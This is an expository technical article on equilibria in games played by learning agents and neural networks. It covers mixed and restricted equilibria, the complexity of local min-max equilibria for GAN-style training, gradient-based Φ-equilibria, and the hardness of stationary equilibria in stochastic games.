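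Mixed strategies solve the problem here. Suppose the $x$ player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and the $y$ player chooses 1/2. The $y$ player's expected loss is $\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac12(1-y)^2$, which is lowest at $y=1/2$, where it equals 1/4. The $x$ player's payoff is $(x-\tfrac12)^2$, which is highest at $x=0$ and $x=1$, where it is also 1/4, so neither player can do better by switching strategies.

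### What mixing over networks costs

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever the payoffs are continuous and the sets of strategies are closed and bounded. In the example, one player needed two choices and the other needed one, but an equilibrium may mix over infinitely many. If the weights can grow without limit, even a mixed equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger wins. Whatever mixture one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time, so no pair of mixtures is an equilibrium.

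A network that outputs action probabilities already randomizes over actions. To mix over networks, a player picks one at random before the game and uses it throughout. PSRO, which trains new networks against a list of old ones, produces mixtures of this kind. Each network on the list must be trained, stored and tested against the opponents' networks. Finding the right networks can also be very hard. In a game with only one player, a mixed equilibrium uses only strategies with the highest possible payoff, and finding that maximum is NP-hard in general when the payoff function has many local maxima.

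Storing separate probabilities for each situation, as the poker programs do, takes far fewer numbers than storing a mixture over whole strategies. A player who remembers everything and can use any strategy does just as well this way. Limited players, which Bowling and Veloso (2004) studied in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, may do much worse.

### Do equilibria survive when agents are limited?

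A player may be unable to use some strategies because its robot has a broken motor or its neural network has too few weights to represent them. Bowling and Veloso asked whether equilibria still exist when each player must choose from a restricted set of strategies. They defined a restricted equilibrium as a choice of strategies, one from each player's set, where no player gains by switching to another strategy in their own set.

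Such an equilibrium need not exist. If each player in rock-paper-scissors must pick one throw and always play it, none of the nine pairs of throws is an equilibrium. Q-learning learns a single preferred action for each situation. Learners that each look for a best reply can only settle at an equilibrium, so two Q-learners can't settle in this game.

Other restrictions still leave an equilibrium. Suppose the column player must throw Paper exactly half the time but can divide the other half between Rock and Scissors. In the restricted equilibrium, the column player throws Rock a third of the time and Scissors a sixth, while the row player throws Paper a third of the time and Scissors two thirds. The column player loses an average of 1/6 per round. Bowling and Veloso proved that a single-round game always has a restricted equilibrium if each player's set of allowed strategies is closed and contains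 every mixture of its members.

That condition is not enough in stochastic games, where the players' actions determine both the rewards and the next state. In a simplified version of their counterexample, the column player chooses Left or Right twice but must use the same probabilities both times, perhaps because its network can't tell the two situations apart. The row player chooses Up or Down once, without seeing those choices, and the column player pays the amount shown.

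| Column player's choices | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Left both times | 1 | 0 |
| Right both times | 0 | 1 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 |

If the column player randomizes, it sometimes chooses Left once and Right once, and then it loses 1 whatever the row player does. Its best reply to any mixture of Up and Down is therefore always Left or always Right. But the row player answers always Left with Up, the column player answers Up with always Right, the row player answers always Right with Down, and the column player returns to always Left, so there is no equilibrium. One would exist if the column player could toss a coin once, before the game, and follow the result both times. The row player would then choose Up half the time, and the column player would lose 1/2 on average.

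Bowling and Veloso proved that a stochastic game with discounted rewards has a restricted equilibrium if each player can adjust its action probabilities in one state without changing them in any other. Neural networks don't meet this condition, because changing a weight to improve play in one state usually changes play in other states.

### Two local targets

If players can't check every alternative strategy, they can at least check the nearby ones. In an approximate local Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$:

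$$u_i(x_i',x_{-i})\le u_i(x_i,x_{-i})+\varepsilon\qquad\text{whenever }\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert\le\delta .$$

This allows a player to stay at a local maximum of its payoff even when a much higher one exists farther away. With $\varepsilon=0$, such an equilibrium may not exist. In the $(x-y)^2$ game, the $y$ player can gain by moving slightly closer whenever $x$ and $y$ differ, and the $x$ player can gain by moving slightly away whenever they are equal.

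A first-order stationary point has to pass a weaker test, which looks only at the slope of each player's payoff:

$$\nabla_i u_i(x)\cdot(x_i'-x_i)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every allowed }x_i'.$$

At a point with $\varepsilon=0$, a gradient step leaves every player in place, because the slope either is zero or points out of the allowed set. At least one such point exists when the allowed set is closed, bounded and convex. The proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as many proofs about Nash equilibria.

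But a slope of zero can mark a minimum as well as a maximum. Suppose both players in the $(x-y)^2$ game follow their gradients from $x=0.6$ and $y=0.5$. The $x$ player moves up and the $y$ player follows at the same speed, so the gap stays at 0.1 until $x$ reaches 1. Then $y$ catches up, both slopes become zero, and learning stops. The $x$ player now earns 0, the lowest payoff in the game, although jumping to $x=0$ would earn 1.

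If a player's slope changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the player can gain at most $L\delta^2/2$ by moving a distance $\delta$ from an exact stationary point. Every stationary point is therefore a local Nash equilibrium to within that error. In the example, $L$ is 2, and the $x$ player would gain exactly 0.01 by stepping back 0.1.

### Why local equilibria are hard to find

Researchers became interested in such points largely because of generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. Another, the discriminator, is trained to tell these images from real ones. The generator wins what the discriminator loses, and neither network's payoff is concave in its own weights. Gradient training often cycles or behaves chaotically on such problems, and Daskalakis asked whether the method or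 the problem caused this.

In ordinary minimization, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps that grows only in proportion to $L/\varepsilon$, even when the function has many valleys. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding an approximate local equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game is much harder. The problem is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium from a payoff table. They also proved that any algorithm that can only query payoffs and slopes at chosen points needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the number of weights, $1/\varepsilon$ and the bounds on the payoff's steepness and curvature.

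Their proof used joint constraints, under which one player's choice restricts what the other may choose. A generator's weights don't restrict a discriminator's, so the theorem didn't cover the case that had motivated it. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues point out in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) that the 2020 query bound holds even when the maximizing player's payoff is concave. That kind of game becomes easy once the players choose independently, so the joint constraints caused at least some of the difficulty.

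The question stayed open until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni's *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* proved PPAD-hardness for players who choose independently. Hardness proofs for Nash equilibrium often make one player copy the other. That fails in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by staying close, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead used the gap between the players' strategies to encode a circuit of logic gates, in which a large $(x-y)^2$ stands for 1 and a small one for 0. If the players close a gap that should stay open, their strategies solve a different PPAD-hard problem encoded in the payoffs. Every local equilibrium therefore solves one of the two hard problems.

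In May Bernasconi and colleagues proved that algorithms restricted to queries need exponentially many queries here too, however much they compute between queries and whether or not P equals PPAD. Then, in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) studied games in which each player picks a single number. Any algorithm that doesn't randomize needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ queries in the worst case, or about a million for an error of $10^{-12}$, ignoring constants. With so few variables, a grid search is still practical at moderate precision.

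These theorems describe the worst case, and nobody has shown that the games used to train image generators are that hard. But they make it unlikely that some adjustment to gradient descent will work on every such game, as plain gradient descent does for minimization. When one player lowers a quantity and the other raises it, that quantity can't measure their joint progress as it does in minimization, where every step lowers it. Daskalakis cites a 2023 method that always reaches a local equilibrium, but it uses second derivatives and isn't guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

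### What gradient ascent does reach

Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, looked for targets that players can reach. They returned to Φ-equilibria, in which no player gains from any rule in a chosen set of deviations. Their table compares the options when payoffs need not be concave, and the main rows are these:

| Target | Always exists? | Difficulty |
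|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium in single strategies | No | NP-hard |
| Mixed Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium | Yes | NP-hard |
| First-order local Nash equilibrium | Yes | PPAD-hard |
| No gain from a finite list of deviations | Yes | Efficient |
| No gain from one small fixed shift, with error about $\delta^2$ | Yes | Efficient |
| No gain from any small deviation, with error far below $\delta^2$ | Yes | NP-hard |

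The finite list can include large changes, such as switching to another specific network. With a list of 1,000 rules and payoffs between 0 and 1, a player's regret falls below 0.1 per round after about 74,000 rounds, with 99% probability. Computing each move takes time proportional to the length of the list, so the method works only if someone can name the deviations worth checking.

For small shifts, the algorithm is ordinary gradient ascent. In every round, each player moves along its own slope,

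$$x_i^{t+1}=\Pi\big[x_i^t+\eta\,\nabla_i u_i(x^t)\big],$$

where $\Pi$ returns a strategy that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. The deviation adds the same shift $v$, of length at most $\delta$, to the player's strategy in every round. If the player never hits the edge of the set, the steps add up to the distance between the first strategy and the last, so to a first approximation the average gain from the shift is

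$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}v\cdot\nabla_i u_i(x^t)=\frac{v\cdot(x_i^{T+1}-x_i^1)}{\eta T}\le\frac{\delta D}{\eta T},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed strategies. This goes to zero as $T$ grows. Cai and colleagues proved that hitting the edge does little harm. With a suitable step size, no shift gains more on average than

$$2G\sqrt{\frac{\delta(\delta+D)}{T}}+\frac{L\delta^2}{2},$$

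where $G$ is the steepest slope. If $G$, $L$ and $D$ are all 1 and $\delta$ is 0.1, then 4,400 rounds with a step size of 0.005 bring the bound down to 0.015.

The guarantee needs no concavity and holds for any number of players, but it is weak. Players who circle forever can satisfy it because their gradients can cancel out over a long run. The two players who ended up together at 1 in the $(x-y)^2$ game also satisfy it, even though one of them earns the least possible. The guarantee also depends on how the deviations are defined. If a shifted strategy stops where it first meets the edge, instead of moving to the nearest allowed point, gradient ascent's regret may never fall.

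*First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (Ahunbay, 2024) extends the argument to shifts that depend on the player's current strategy. A player may deviate along the slope of any smooth function $h$, and the gains again nearly cancel, leaving an average gain of about $[h(x^{T+1})-h(x^1)]/(\eta T)$. When all players use the same shrinking step sizes, the average gain falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. Testing against these deviations rules out more outcomes than testing against fixed shifts, and with suitable functions the test is equivalent to ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium in games with payoff tables. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) gives another gradient-based equilibrium, which players can reach by learning independently in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of weights and in $1/\varepsilon$.

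### Games with states

A network that plays a long game often maps the current state to a probability for each action. This strategy is stationary, meaning it uses the same probabilities whenever the same state comes up. Discounted stochastic games, where later rewards count for less, always have a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, but finding one is PPAD-hard. In a game with a single state, the players could settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program finds quickly.

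*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that this escape fails when there are many states. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if two players take turns, each reward counts half as much as the one before, and a small fixed error is allowed. When players take turns, only one of them acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions for a shared signal to coordinate, and every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The proof builds a circuit out of states, in which the probability of an action at one state is an input to decisions at others. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) also shows that computing a stationary Nash equilibrium stays hard when players take turns, although some additional restrictions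 on the rewards make it easy.

The difficulty is circular because the best action now depends on how the players will act later, and a stationary strategy has to use the same rule now and later. Strategies that depend on the time avoid this, since each step then depends only on the next one. For example, if each reward counts half as much as the one before, everything after the seventh step makes up less than 1% of the total and can be ignored. The players can first solve the seventh step, which is an ordinary payoff table at each state. They then add the resulting values to the rewards at the sixth step, solve those tables, and continue back to the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same precision takes 459 steps. A network can use such a strategy if the step number is one of its inputs.

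This calculation requires knowing the rules of the game. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang also gave an algorithm, SPoCMAR, that learns from sampled games. The players run no-regret learners at each state, starting with the last step, and the algorithm keeps earlier strategies that reached rarely visited states so that it can return to them. The number of sampled games it needs is proportional to

$$\frac{H^{10}S^3A}{\varepsilon^3},$$

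apart from logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the largest number of actions any player has. The number of combinations of actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players, doesn't appear. Still, seven steps, ten states, three actions and an error of 0.1 already give nearly $10^{15}$ games, so the algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. An alternative called V-learning also avoids the exponential growth, but as Garrido-Merchán notes, the strategies it returns depend on the history of play as well as on the state.

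Because the 2022 proof relied on players taking turns, the problem might still have been easy in other games. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) ruled out one natural candidate, games in which both players affect the rewards but only one determines the next state. A coarse correlated equilibrium of these games need not be a Nash equilibrium, but finding a stationary one is still PPAD-hard. If the players may share a random number before the game, however, no-regret learning quickly finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. This equilibrium is a list of pairs of stationary strategies, and the shared number selects the pair that the players use throughout the game. The remedy is the same as tossing a coin before the game in Bowling and Veloso's example, and it has the same drawback as mixing over networks, since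 each player has to store every strategy on its side of the list.
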